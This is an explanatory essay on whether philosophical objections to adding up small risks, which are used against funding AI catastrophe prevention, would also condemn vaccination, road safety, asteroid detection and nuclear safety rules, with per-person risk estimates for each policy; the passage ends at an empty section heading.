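# Whether objections to adding up small risks also condemn public health and safety policy

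## What does it mean to refuse to add up small risks?

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up different people's gains or losses, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Governments do this routinely. A road authority that pays for crash barriers adds up tiny reductions in danger across every driver who will pass them, and a health ministry that buys a vaccine does the same across a population. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, have no objection to this. Many other philosophers think we should sometimes, or always, disregard such sums when deciding what to do. Heikkinen (2022) groups their positions as "anti-aggregative" in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*.

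The dispute matters in practice because projects to prevent catastrophes, including those caused by AI, typically lower each person's chance of dying by a tiny amount, for a great many people. The same money could save someone who will otherwise certainly die. Critics with anti-aggregative sympathies argue that the tiny reductions cannot outweigh that one life. Their opponents reply that the same reasoning would condemn ordinary public health and safety policy. Judging this exchange requires understanding what anti-aggregative views forbid and why people hold them.

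### Two cases, three answers

The best-known case comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. During a World Cup match, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and mashed his hand, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Waiting will not make his injury worse. Scanlon concludes that we must free Jones now, however many people are watching.

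Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, offers a starker version, Late Train. A bystander sees an unconscious man on the track ahead of a large driverless train. She can pull a lever to brake the train, making all N passengers very late, or let it run him over. Curran stipulates that lateness is the only harm to the passengers or anyone else, so the delay will not wreck the economy or keep anyone from urgent medical care. It seems that the bystander must pull the lever, however large N is.

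Heikkinen sorts the possible positions by how they answer one question. Suppose you can save either one person from a very serious harm or n people from a less serious one. Is there any n for which you should save the larger group?

On a fully aggregative view, the answer is always yes. With enough viewers, Jones should wait, and with enough late passengers, the man should die. On a non-aggregative view, the answer is always no, and we should help the person with the most to lose. On a partially aggregative view, the answer depends on how close the two harms are. Ten people facing quadriplegia may together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of late passengers could. Most people's judgements about cases seem to fit this view. The fully non-aggregative view also fits Late Train, but it requires letting the ten become quadriplegic. The partial view avoids that, but it raises the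 question of how close in strength a weaker claim must be to a stronger one to count against it. Philosophers call this closeness relevance.

### Comparing claims one at a time

Scanlon's verdict about Jones follows from contractualism, the general theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any principle that permits it. Someone can't reasonably reject a principle just because it leaves them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a reasonable person withdraws an objection on seeing that every alternative would burden someone else more.

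Much of the later discussion is framed in terms of claims rather than principles. A claim (some writers say "complaint") is the reason one person can press for or against an option because of how it affects them. Two claims compete when we cannot satisfy both. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain or lose. In Alex Voorhoeve's partially aggregative theory, which Tomlin (2017) sets out step by step in *On Limited Aggregation*, a claim is also stronger the worse off the person would be without help.

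Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes two restrictions that turn this into an anti-aggregative view. Under the personal-reasons restriction, people may object only to what a principle does to them, so nobody can complain that it lowers the total well-being in the world. Under the individualist restriction, people may not pool their objections, so we have to weigh each person's claim against each competing claim one at a time, which is called pairwise comparison.

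Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on charitable spending, compares two principles for Transmitter Room. The first tells us to prevent serious harm to a few people even if this means minor inconvenience for many. A viewer can object that he would miss a few minutes of football. The second tells us to do whatever would help the most people, and Jones can object that he would suffer more electric shocks. Because his objection is far stronger than any single viewer's, he can reasonably reject the second principle and no viewer can reasonably reject the first, however many viewers there are.

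### Why accept the restrictions?

Some theorists refuse to add up claims partly because doing so seems to give the wrong answer about the man on the track. But such cases may not be strong evidence. Bertram (2006) quoted the Jones passage in a philosophy blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, and remarked, half-jokingly, that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. One reader replied more seriously that Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, which may explain the intuition, and that our intuitions about very large numbers are poor anyway. Late Train is less open to the first point because its passengers also suffer a harm, though a small one, but it is just as open to the second.

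A deeper motive is what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. One person can sensibly accept a painful injection now to avoid an illness later, because the same person feels the pain and gets the benefit. Curran argues that when we weigh a million people's delays against one person's death, nobody has one huge complaint against the delays, because nobody would suffer all of them.

The remaining motive is respect. Frances Kamm argues that counting trivial losses at all, when someone's life is at stake, fails to take seriously what that person stands to lose. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2017) draws on both ideas. It argues that we should identify with each person separately, and count a claim only if we could sympathise with its holder's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

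These motives do not all support the same view. Taken literally, the separateness of persons counts against adding up deaths as much as delays, since no single person suffers more than one of the deaths. Respect for the person with the most at stake allows more adding up, because counting someone who faces quadriplegia does not insult someone who faces death. A strict ban on adding up also has ugly results. In a case suggested by Derek Parfit's work, either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years, or a million people will each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. Compared with each of the million in turn, the one person has the stronger claim by a day, so a strict ban would favor sparing that person and letting the million suffer.

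### Saving five rather than one

The ban on adding up different people's claims seems to cause problems even where everyone faces the same harm. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each of the six has an equal claim to be rescued, and under the ban the five swimmers' claims can't be added together. John Taurek, whose 1977 article made the problem famous, concluded that he would toss a coin in such a case.

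Most people think the lifeguard must save the five swimmers rather than the one, and Scanlon tried in 1998 to show that a contractualist can agree without adding up claims. He argued that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of any one of the five. If the lifeguard then tosses a coin, each of the other four can protest that she is deciding exactly as she would have if they had not been there, so their presence should break the tie. Zhang (2024) objects in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that a lottery weighted by numbers would also let each person's presence make a difference. He adds that on Scanlon's argument each member of the larger group has a claim of the same strength whether the group contains two people or a billion.

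Scanlon has since changed his mind about this argument and, in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), also says it was a mistake to bar aggregation by comparing claims strictly one against one. Contractualism was meant to justify principles in light of everyone's reasons, and considering only the single strongest opposing reason leaves out most people's reasons. On his new account, someone who wants to reject a principle must consider everyone who would lose if it were rejected. Their reasons add up for that person much as a father's reasons to go home early add up when his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her practise. The ground for rejecting a principle must still belong to a single individual.

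Under Scanlon's new account, Jones should still be rescued. Scanlon now thinks that the viewers' enjoyment doesn't count because we owe no consideration to a stranger's passing pleasure when another person is in great pain. The number of viewers can still matter for other decisions, such as when to schedule maintenance on the transmitter. He admits that he has no general account of when a reason is relevant, or of how many lesser burdens balance a greater one. Still, Scanlon was the best-known defender of the strict ban and no longer supports it, so a critic of catastrophe prevention who relies on the ban can no longer cite him.

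### Worse outcomes and wrong acts

There are two ways to explain why the bystander should stop the train. One is to deny that any number of late passengers could be a worse outcome than a death, which is a claim about value. The other is to accept that some enormous number of delays would together be worse than the death, but hold that letting the man die would still be wrong, which is a claim about what we may do.

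Curran sets aside the claim about value, partly because she finds it implausible, and most of the debate over catastrophe prevention concerns the claim about wrongness. Repeating that a project does more good therefore does not answer an anti-aggregative critic. She can agree that the project would save more lives on average than a hospital treatment, and even that funding it would have better expected results, and still maintain that we owe the patient the treatment.

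### Claims when nobody knows who will die

The harms discussed so far have been certain, but safety policy deals with risks. We can assess claims based on risk in two ways. Ex ante, we ask how much an option changes each particular person's prospects before the outcome is known. Ex post, we consider the harms that someone will suffer, whoever that turns out to be, and discount each harm by how unlikely it is.

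Curran's Dose Distribution case, adapted from Norman Daniels, shows how much the two can differ. There are five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a disease that will almost certainly kill him unless he takes all five doses, which would almost certainly cure him. Caspar, Donald, Elizabeth, Frances and Gerald are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and nobody can tell which. Giving them one dose each would protect all five.

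If certain death gives a person a claim of strength 1, and we treat Bernard's near-certain death as certain, then ex ante he has a claim of 1 and each of the other five has a claim of 0.2, for a one-in-five risk of death. Pairwise comparison favors Bernard, whose claim is five times as strong as each of the others'. Someone who aggregates would add the five claims, get 1, and call it a tie. Ex post, one of the five will die without the vaccine, and that person's claim is 1, the same as Bernard's, even though we don't yet know who it is.

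Curran also varies the risk. In one variant, there is only a 60 per cent chance that one of the five will fall ill. In another, each of them runs a separate one-in-five risk, so anywhere from none to all of them might die. The table shows how strong the claims are in each version, assuming the five share the danger equally.

| Version | Bernard | The five, ex ante | The five, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
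| Exactly one will fall ill | 1 | 0.2 each | 1 |
| 60% chance that exactly one falls ill | 1 | 0.12 each | 0.6 |
| Separate one-in-five risks | 1 | 0.2 each | 0.67, 0.26, 0.06, 0.007, 0.0003 |

In the last row, the strength of the claim held by "the first person who would die" is set by the chance that at least one of the five dies, about 0.67. The strength of the second person's claim is set by the chance that at least two die, about 0.26, and so on. These chances sum to 1, the expected number of deaths, but only someone willing to aggregate may add them up.

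Bernard is what philosophers and health economists call an identified life, someone whose life we know in advance is at stake. The one person among the five who will die is a statistical life, counted in an expected number of deaths before we know who will die. Measuring claims ex ante tends to favour identified lives, because a danger spread over many people leaves each of them with only a small claim. If exactly one of a million people were going to die, rather than one of five, each ex ante claim would shrink to a millionth, while the ex post claim would stay at 1.

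Ex ante reasoning can even count against a precaution when no patient like Bernard is on the other side. In another of Curran's examples, exactly one of a million people will die unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. So ex ante all million have a claim against the pill, although it would save one of their lives. Scanlon measured claims ex post in his 1998 book, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists now prefer the ex ante method or some mixture of the two.

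## How does the case against catastrophe prevention seem to reach ordinary safety policy?

The choice between Bernard and the five healthy people resembles many choices between rescuing someone now and preventing a possible disaster. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) uses this resemblance to argue against longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Longtermists point out that the future may hold so many people that even a tiny chance of helping them does an enormous amount of good on average. Curran objects that this gives us a duty, or even a permission, to help them rather than someone dying now only if we add up different people's claims.

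### Ten patients and a hundred million citizens

In the case she calls Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or he can give the money to AI security research. The 100 million people of some country face a one-in-a-million risk that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them during their lifetimes, and his donation would halve that risk. On average that saves 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment. The people at risk are already alive, so the case doesn't depend on what we owe to future generations.

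Ex ante, each patient has a claim of almost 1 and each citizen has a claim of 0.0000005, so a patient's claim is about two million times as strong. Pairwise comparison gives priority to the stronger individual claim, and Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients. She argues that measuring claims ex post doesn't help the citizens, because the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one. Partial aggregation doesn't help them either, because in her view such weak claims aren't relevant to a claim to be saved from near-certain death. If she is right, it is wrong for Arthur to fund the research when he could treat the patients instead.

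Another paper, *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, also concludes, though more cautiously, that a strict ban on aggregation probably doesn't support strong forms of longtermism.

### From missed football to small probabilities

In their Rethink Priorities essay on contractualism and charity, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author reach a similar verdict in three steps. They compare giving to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets, with giving to projects that slightly reduce the risk of human extinction.

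The argument starts from Transmitter Room. If we must free Jones however many viewers it inconveniences, then we should prevent a few grave harms that would otherwise certainly happen rather than any number of comparatively tiny ones. Freeing Jones takes something away from the viewers, whereas preventing the grave harms only means not helping people who face tiny ones, which should be even easier to justify.

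Next, Fischer and his co-author treat small probabilities of a grave harm like small harms. This step assumes that we measure claims ex ante, by the risk each person faces before the outcome is known. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, and you can eliminate either her risk or theirs. Protecting the 200 would prevent two deaths on average, compared with 0.5 for protecting Amy. But Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's, and they think it probably wins, for the same reason that Jones's claim beats each viewer's.

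Their last step is the empirical claim that bed nets reduce some people's chance of dying by much more than a donation to prevent extinction reduces anyone's. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at one in a million and the largest human-made risk other than AI at one in thirty. A project that removed one ten-thousandth of that one-in-thirty risk would lower each person's chance of dying by about one in 300,000. They concede that the verdict could change if the risk from AI is high enough and a donor can reduce it enough.

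Treating small probabilities like small harms is the most questionable of these moves. No viewer loses more than a few minutes of football, however many viewers there are. A 1 per cent risk of death for each of 200 people is different because, if the risks are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one person dies. So someone who refuses to add up lost minutes of football could consistently think that we should protect the 200.

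Readers of the essay noticed that this step is a problem even for bed nets. A charity that hands out nets doesn't know which recipients would otherwise die of malaria, and each has only a small chance of being one of them. One reader imagined a patient, Mary, whose cure would cost a billion dollars, or about three dollars from every American. A net also costs about three dollars, so the same money would buy about 330 million nets. Even if each net had a 0.3 per cent chance of saving a life, which is too high for an average net, no recipient's claim would be nearly as strong as Mary's, although the nets would save nearly a million people. Fischer replied that the problem was "bad but not a dealbreaker", since he prefers to draw on a range of moral theories and acknowledge the problems with each.

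### The volcano and the patient

Governments often face choices like this. In one of Curran's examples, Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would eliminate that risk. The alternative is an expensive treatment that would almost certainly cure one patient who already has the disease. The pill would save 5,000 people on average, but the patient has by far the strongest ex ante claim. Curran says that handing out the pill looks much like many existing health policies.

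Her Natural Disaster case is about public safety. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing them all. An expensive engineering project would eliminate the danger. In a faraway city, Donald has an illness that will kill him unless he gets an expensive treatment, and there isn't enough money for both. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, but Donald's claim is 2,000 times as strong as any resident's. Measuring claims ex post gives the same answer as in Catastrophic Risk. Without the project, either all ten million residents die or none do, so each resident's claim against death is still discounted by 99.95 per cent.

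The table compares the cases, with claims measured ex ante.

| Case | People protected | Cut in each one's risk of death | Lives saved on average | Who loses out | Strength of that person's claim, relative to each protected person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different Probabilities (Amy) | 200 | 1% | 2 | One person with a 50% risk | 50 times |
| Natural Disaster | 10 million | 0.05% | 5,000 | One patient | 2,000 times |
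| Chancy Treatment | 100 million | 0.005% | 5,000 | One patient | 20,000 times |
| Catastrophic Risk | 100 million | 0.00005% | 50 | Ten patients | 2 million times |

The case for protecting the many is much stronger in Natural Disaster than in Catastrophic Risk, because each person stands to gain a thousand times as much and only one patient loses out. So we could be confident about the volcano and still have doubts about Arthur's donation. But under a strict ban on aggregation, that difference doesn't matter, because Donald only needs a stronger claim than each resident taken alone. This is true however large the city is and however much his treatment costs. The ban therefore implies that as long as some patient like Donald is waiting, the money should go to him.

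We can now set out the reductio:

1. If an anti-aggregative view is correct, it is wrong to spend money on reducing many people's risk of death by a tiny amount when the same money could save someone who will otherwise almost certainly die.
2. Many ordinary public health and safety policies reduce each person's risk of death by only a tiny amount, and the money they cost could save such a person.
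3. So if an anti-aggregative view is correct, those policies are wrong.
4. Those policies are not wrong.
5. So the anti-aggregative view is not correct.

The claim that the policies are not wrong requires only that a government may protect the city, not that it must. Curran also finds the stronger claim plausible, that governments have a duty to deal with such dangers even if this takes some resources away from people at high risk.

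Someone who wants to keep an anti-aggregative view could respond in several ways. They could accept the conclusion about the policies and send the money to Donald. They could argue that real policies reduce individual risks by more than a tiny amount, or that a better version of the view doesn't condemn them. Or they could say that governments have other moral reasons to adopt the policies, strong enough to outweigh Donald's claim. But a critic of catastrophe prevention needs a response that supporters of AI research can't also use. If the critic finds none, the objection to Arthur's donation fails, though we would still need to know whether his donation halves the risk before calling it a good use of money.

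Curran raises this objection against her own view. She calls it "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite" and says it casts doubt on whether contractualism can be put into practice. She tries to avoid it mainly by judging disaster precautions together as a programme and by pointing out that many of them reliably work when a disaster happens. Her 2022 working paper had already raised the worry about natural disasters, and neither it nor the 2025 article settles the matter. She still thinks that a plausible theory must not let the man die in Late Train and must at least permit us to deal with catastrophic risks and natural disasters, but she suggests that there may be no moral theory that can consistently do both.

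### Speed limits, flight paths and gridlock

Philosophers made related objections long before anyone applied them to AI. In a 1997 article on whether enough headaches could outweigh a death, Alastair Norcross used the example of speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, and the main benefit of not having one is convenience. Yet most people don't think it is wrong to allow faster driving. Norcross took this as evidence that we let many small conveniences outweigh some deaths.

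Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter estimate that the 1995 repeal of the federal speed limit of 55 miles per hour led to 12,545 deaths by 2005, Access Magazine reports. An opponent of aggregation can reply that most of the people who run the risk on the roads also enjoy the convenience, whereas Jones gets nothing from the football match.

That reply doesn't cover everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with air travel. Debris falling from a plane kills him. Even before the accident, Jeb could object that the flights exposed him to a risk and gave him nothing in return.

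The example comes partly from Ashford's *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003). Ashford argued that contractualism currently demands about as much help for people in need as utilitarianism does. She added that utilitarianism would demand much less in a better world, while contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any world we could realistically bring about. This matters because people turn to contractualism partly to escape utilitarianism's extreme demands.

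In 2012, the legal scholar Barbara Fried made a more sweeping attack in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* She examined the principles that contractualists had proposed for conduct that is useful but might injure someone. She argued that many of them amount to aggregation under another name, and that the rest would "rule out all action" if we applied them to ordinary life.

If people knew in advance how a proposed rule would turn out for them, those it would kill would have a strong objection to it. Fried's example is a flu vaccine that kills one in a million recipients. If ten million people get it, about ten will die, and each of them would have a much stronger objection to the vaccine than anyone who would merely have caught the flu and recovered. The same is true of almost any rule that permits a risky activity, since the activity will eventually kill somebody. Fried calls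 the result "moral gridlock", a phrase borrowed from John Broome.

Better precautions don't solve the problem. In another of her examples, a city wants to build a stadium. Four passers-by will die if it spends $1 million on safety during construction, two if it spends $10 million, and one if it spends $50 billion. No amount of spending prevents every death, so someone always has grounds to veto the stadium.

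If we instead ask people before anyone knows who will be unlucky, nearly everyone has reason to accept the vaccine. But Fried argues that this reintroduces aggregation, because when people face similar risks and benefits, the rule that is best for each person's prospects is roughly the one that produces the most total benefit. She thinks judging policies by prospects therefore rules out too little, whereas judging them by outcomes rules out too much.

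Scanlon saw part of this problem in 1998. He thought we may build new television transmitters even though some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, provided the builders take reasonable precautions. A ban on all such risks, he wrote, would be "too confining". Fried replies that Scanlon here abandons pairwise comparison and instead weighs serious harm to a few against smaller benefits to many. Her criticism seems fair unless he can say what makes a precaution reasonable without adding up its costs and benefits.

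### Forbidding risks and refusing to reduce them

People often confuse two charges against anti-aggregative views. The first, which we can call the gridlock charge, is that these views forbid activities that impose small risks on people. Fried presses this charge, and Norcross's speed limits and Jeb's flight path illustrate it. The second, which we can call the spending charge, is that these views forbid spending money on small reductions in risk when the money could rescue someone instead. Natural Disaster illustrates this charge.

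If the gridlock charge is right, anti-aggregative views give far too much protection to the person whom a vaccine or a falling plane will kill. The spending charge, if right, would show the opposite fault, that these views give far too little protection to people whom a volcano might kill, because nobody can yet say that any one of them is likely to die.

In 1998, Sophia Reibetanz described a case that raises a problem similar to the spending charge, though it involves no money. A hundred labourers are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one person can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give that person pneumonia. If the mine isn't disarmed, it will seriously injure one of the labourers, but nobody knows which one. The injury is ten times worse than pneumonia. Measured ex ante, each labourer's one-in-a-hundred chance of injury gives them a claim only a tenth as strong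 as the claim not to get pneumonia. Under pairwise comparison, nobody has to disarm the mine. Fried notes that even defenders of measuring claims ex ante find this result unacceptable.

Someone could accept one charge and reject the other. Fried sets out to discuss only activities that might harm others, and she says in a note that it is unclear whether Scanlon applies pairwise comparison as strictly to our duty to help people as to our duty not to harm them. The charges also tend to threaten different versions of contractualism. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, observes that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are, while ex post views have implausible implications about imposing risks on society. The division isn't perfect, since Jeb has an ex ante objection to flying and the residents below the volcano have only weak claims on either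 method.

Many policies face both charges, for different reasons.

| Area | Gridlock charge | Spending charge |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Giving people a vaccine with rare fatal side effects | Buying vaccine for healthy people while a patient goes untreated |
| Roads | Allowing people to drive, or to drive fast | Paying for crash barriers |
| Nuclear power | Allowing plants to operate | Paying for inspections that make an unlikely accident less likely |
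| Asteroids | None, since detection puts nobody in danger | Paying for telescopes to find them |

The gridlock charge also applies to much ordinary commerce. In *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, Waisman lists skyscrapers, prescription drugs and power plants among the things that expose workers, consumers or bystanders to serious risks, which most people tolerate as long as someone takes reasonable precautions.

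It is less clear whether the objection to spending applies to safety rules that cost the government little. A lower speed limit mainly makes drivers' trips longer, and a stricter rule for nuclear plants may slightly raise everyone's electricity bill. Neither takes treatment away from someone like Donald, unless the government could have collected the same resources and spent them on him. An anti-aggregative view may even require stricter speed limits than we have now, which is why Norcross could use speed limits to argue against such a view. The objection to spending is strongest where a single budget could pay for either the precaution or the patient. It also matters most for catastrophe prevention, because critics object to spending money on it while there are people to rescue.

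A natural answer to the gridlock charge makes the spending charge worse, so a defender has to be careful about answering the charges separately. Curran imagines a new flight path over a remote island whose one inhabitant would face a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. If we count the islander's claim as a full-strength claim against death, no amount of convenience for passengers could justify the route. So Curran follows Michael Otsuka in discounting the claim by how unlikely the death is, which permits the flights. But the same discount leaves each resident below the volcano with a claim only one two-thousandth as strong as Donald's. Without the discount, the residents and Donald would have equal claims, and a contractualist who lets numbers break ties could protect the city but would also have to ground the planes.

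## How much do vaccines, road safety, asteroid detection and nuclear rules lower one person's risk?

In her volcano example, Curran stipulates that each person living below the volcano gains a 1-in-2,000 chance of staying alive. For real policies, we have to work the number out. The reductio's second premise includes the factual claim that many ordinary health and safety policies lower each person's risk of death by only a tiny amount. This is true of some policies and false of others.

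To find how much a policy lowers one person's risk, we estimate how many more people would die each year without it and divide by the number of people it covers. A policy that prevents 50 deaths a year among 10 million people lowers the average person's risk by 1 in 200,000 each year. For a lifetime figure, we can multiply by 71 years, the global average lifespan used in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025). The exact lifetime figure for a yearly risk r is 1 − (1 − r)^71, but for risks this small the answer is almost the same.

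### Measles vaccination

Measles spreads through the air and mainly affects children. How much the vaccine does for a child depends heavily on where the child lives.

India is a good example of a country with a heavy measles burden. *Progress Toward Measles Elimination*, a report on South-East Asia, estimates that vaccination prevented 6.5 million measles deaths in India between 2003 and 2020, with a plausible range of 5.1 to 7.9 million. India had roughly 25 million births a year, or 450 million over those eighteen years, so vaccination saved about 1 in 70 of the children born. Spread over the whole population of about 1.25 billion, the same deaths amount to a reduction in each person's risk of death of about 1 in 3,400 a year, though hardly any adult's risk fell that much.

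Two larger modelling studies give lower figures for poorer countries as a group. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* covers 98 countries and finds that measles vaccination prevented 6.9 deaths per 1,000 people vaccinated between 2000 and 2019, or 1 in 145. *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* gives 6.5 per 1,000, or 1 in 154, for vaccinations from 2000 to 2030. The second figure is lower partly because that study counts a child once for each dose.

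All of these numbers come from models, since nobody can count deaths that didn't happen. Antoni, Ferrari and colleagues estimate in *Progress towards measles elimination* (2025) that the measles vaccine prevented 58.7 million deaths worldwide between 2000 and 2024. An earlier report, also called *Progress Toward Measles Elimination*, gave 60.3 million for a period one year shorter. The total fell because the modellers now think that people in some populous countries catch measles at older ages, when it is less likely to kill them. Even the number of actual deaths is uncertain. Antoni and colleagues estimate about 95,000 for 2024, with a range of 33,000 to 199,000. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) gives 72,000 for 2025.

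In the United States, the same vaccine lowers each child's risk much less. Popular Science's *US could see millions of measles cases if vaccination rates keep dropping* reports the official estimate that before the vaccine arrived in 1963, 3 to 4 million Americans caught measles each year and 400 to 500 of them died. That is one death for every 6,000 to 10,000 infections. Nearly every child eventually caught measles, so a child's lifetime risk of dying from it was about 1 in 8,000, and vaccination removes almost all of that risk. Averaged over the 185 million people in the country at the time, the risk of dying from measles was about 1 in 410,000 a year.

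The American figure may be far too low. *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* (Kiang, Bubar and Maldonado, 2025) simulates four diseases over 25 years. At current vaccination rates, it predicts 851,300 measles cases and 2,550 deaths, or 3 deaths per 1,000 cases. If everyone caught measles and 3 in 1,000 died, the vaccine would save about 1 in 330 people, which is 24 times the estimate based on the years before 1963. Fatality rates based on reported cases tend to be too high because many mild cases go unreported, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

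Governments usually decide whether to pay for a campaign that raises vaccination a little, not whether to vaccinate everyone or nobody. According to Scimex's *Low vaccination rates could help eliminated diseases return*, 5 per cent more vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella would cut measles cases in the same simulations from over 850,000 to under 6,000. If deaths fell in proportion, this would save about 2,530 people out of 340 million. The average American's risk of dying would fall by 1 in 134,000 over the 25 years, or about 1 in 3.4 million a year.

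A small increase in vaccination can have a large effect because of herd immunity, which means that enough people are immune to stop a disease from spreading widely. For measles, about 95 per cent of people need to be vaccinated. Kraaijeveld (2023), in *On the Concept and Ethics of Vaccination for the Sake of Others*, points out that one person's decision is highly unlikely to substantially affect whether a population reaches that level. So how much the vaccine protects one child depends on what other families do, and part of the benefit goes to unvaccinated people.

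Measles deaths are somewhat correlated, because one infection leads to others. But most people survive an outbreak, and in a large country with many cases, somebody will almost certainly die. For our purposes, measles is therefore much closer to an independent risk than to an all-or-nothing one.

### Seat belts and speed limits

Nugent and colleagues list 366 road deaths a year in Massachusetts, which has 7.1 million people. That is a risk of 1 in 19,400 per person each year, or about 1 in 270 over a lifetime. Massachusetts has some of the safest roads in the country, and the average American's risk is roughly twice as high.

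A seat belt roughly halves the risk of dying for someone in the front seat. Half of the Massachusetts risk is 1 in 39,000 a year, or 1 in 550 over a lifetime. If someone makes 1,000 car trips a year, wearing the belt for one of them lowers their risk by about 1 in 39 million. This rough estimate is too low in that most people in Massachusetts already wear belts and would face a higher risk without them, but too high in that some road deaths are of pedestrians and cyclists.

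A speed limit lowers each person's risk less than a seat belt does. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter estimated that repealing the federal limit caused 12,545 deaths over ten years, or about 1,250 a year, which was 3 per cent of American road deaths at the time. With a population of about 280 million, keeping the limit would have lowered the average person's risk of dying by 1 in 223,000 a year, or about 1 in 3,100 over a lifetime. The estimate depends on separating the effect of higher speeds from the effects of other changes on the roads in those years.

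Road deaths are the clearest example of independent risk. A fatal crash usually kills one or two people and doesn't affect whether a stranger dies in another town. The annual total is therefore fairly predictable, although nobody knows who will die.

### Asteroid surveys

Astronomers search for near-Earth asteroids so that we could deflect one that was going to hit us. This now looks possible, because NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid's moon about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second. With years or decades of warning, a similar push could make an asteroid miss Earth.

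Nugent and colleagues simulated the orbits of 5 million objects over 150 years to estimate how often asteroids more than 140 metres across hit the Earth. Three of them hit, which gives each object a chance of 4 in a billion per year. Multiplying by an estimated 22,800 real objects gives one impact every 11,000 years. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three hits, and two other recent studies estimated a rate less than half as high.

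They note that such an impact is more likely than that a particular person will be struck by lightning. This is true but easy to misread, because it compares an impact anywhere on Earth with a lightning strike on one individual. An individual's risk of death also depends on how many people an impact would kill. An asteroid a few hundred metres wide could destroy a city, or it could fall in the ocean and kill no one. Suppose, generously, that it kills an average of one million of the world's 8.1 billion people. Each person's risk is then 1 in 11,000 multiplied by 1 in 8,100, or about 1 in 89 million a year. An American is about eight times as likely to be killed by lightning.

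Surveys have found between 38 and 55 per cent of these asteroids, and none found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting us. The search still lowered our risk, because before it began any of them might have been on course for the Earth, and finding one that was would have given us a chance to deflect it. If deflection always worked, finding 46 per cent of the asteroids would remove 46 per cent of the risk. That would lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 190 million a year, or 1 in 2.7 million over a lifetime.

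Asteroids over 1 kilometre across make up at most about 5 per cent of those over 140 metres, so they should hit Earth no more than once in 220,000 years, but an impact could darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests around the world. If it killed one person in ten, the risk to each of us would be 1 in 2.2 million a year. Astronomers have already found more than 90 per cent of these larger asteroids. On these assumptions, the search has lowered each person's lifetime risk by about 1 in 34,000, 80 times as much as the search for smaller ones.

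An asteroid would have to be larger still to kill everyone, perhaps about 10 kilometres wide, like the one that probably wiped out the dinosaurs. Toby Ord estimates a one in a million chance of human extinction by asteroid over the next century. Even perfect detection and defence could therefore lower a person's lifetime risk of dying in such an impact by only about 1 in 1.4 million.

Asteroid surveys may still be worth the money even though they do almost nothing for any one person. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the early surveys cost 14 cents per life saved on average. That estimate counts people who would otherwise never be born, and Thorstad argues that calculations of this kind often exaggerate the benefits enormously. Even so, the surveys can look like an excellent bargain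 to someone who adds up everyone's gains.

Asteroid risk is strongly correlated across people. An impact that destroyed a city would kill many people there and nobody elsewhere, and an extinction-level impact would kill everyone.

### A safety requirement for a nuclear reactor

The benefit of a single reactor safety requirement is hard to measure because the accidents it guards against are so rare, but the historical record and some assumptions allow a rough estimate. The world's commercial reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years. Two accidents in that time, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, released very large amounts of radioactive material. That suggests a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000 at each reactor, though many modern plants should be safer than this.

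Suppose a new requirement, such as better backup power for the cooling pumps, halves the yearly chance of a large release at one nuclear plant from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If a release would eventually kill 1 in 1,000 of the people living nearby, each neighbour's risk of death falls by 1 in 20 million a year, or about 1 in 280,000 over a lifetime.

Both assumptions could be badly wrong. A requirement that halved the risk would be unusually effective, and the share of neighbours who died would depend on the wind, the size of the release and how quickly people got away. The answer could easily be 100 times smaller. It would be larger at a badly designed plant, where the chance of an accident is already higher.

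The neighbours' risks are correlated, since the same accident would threaten all of them. But a release would probably kill some of them rather than all or none, mostly through cancers years later.

### Comparing the policies

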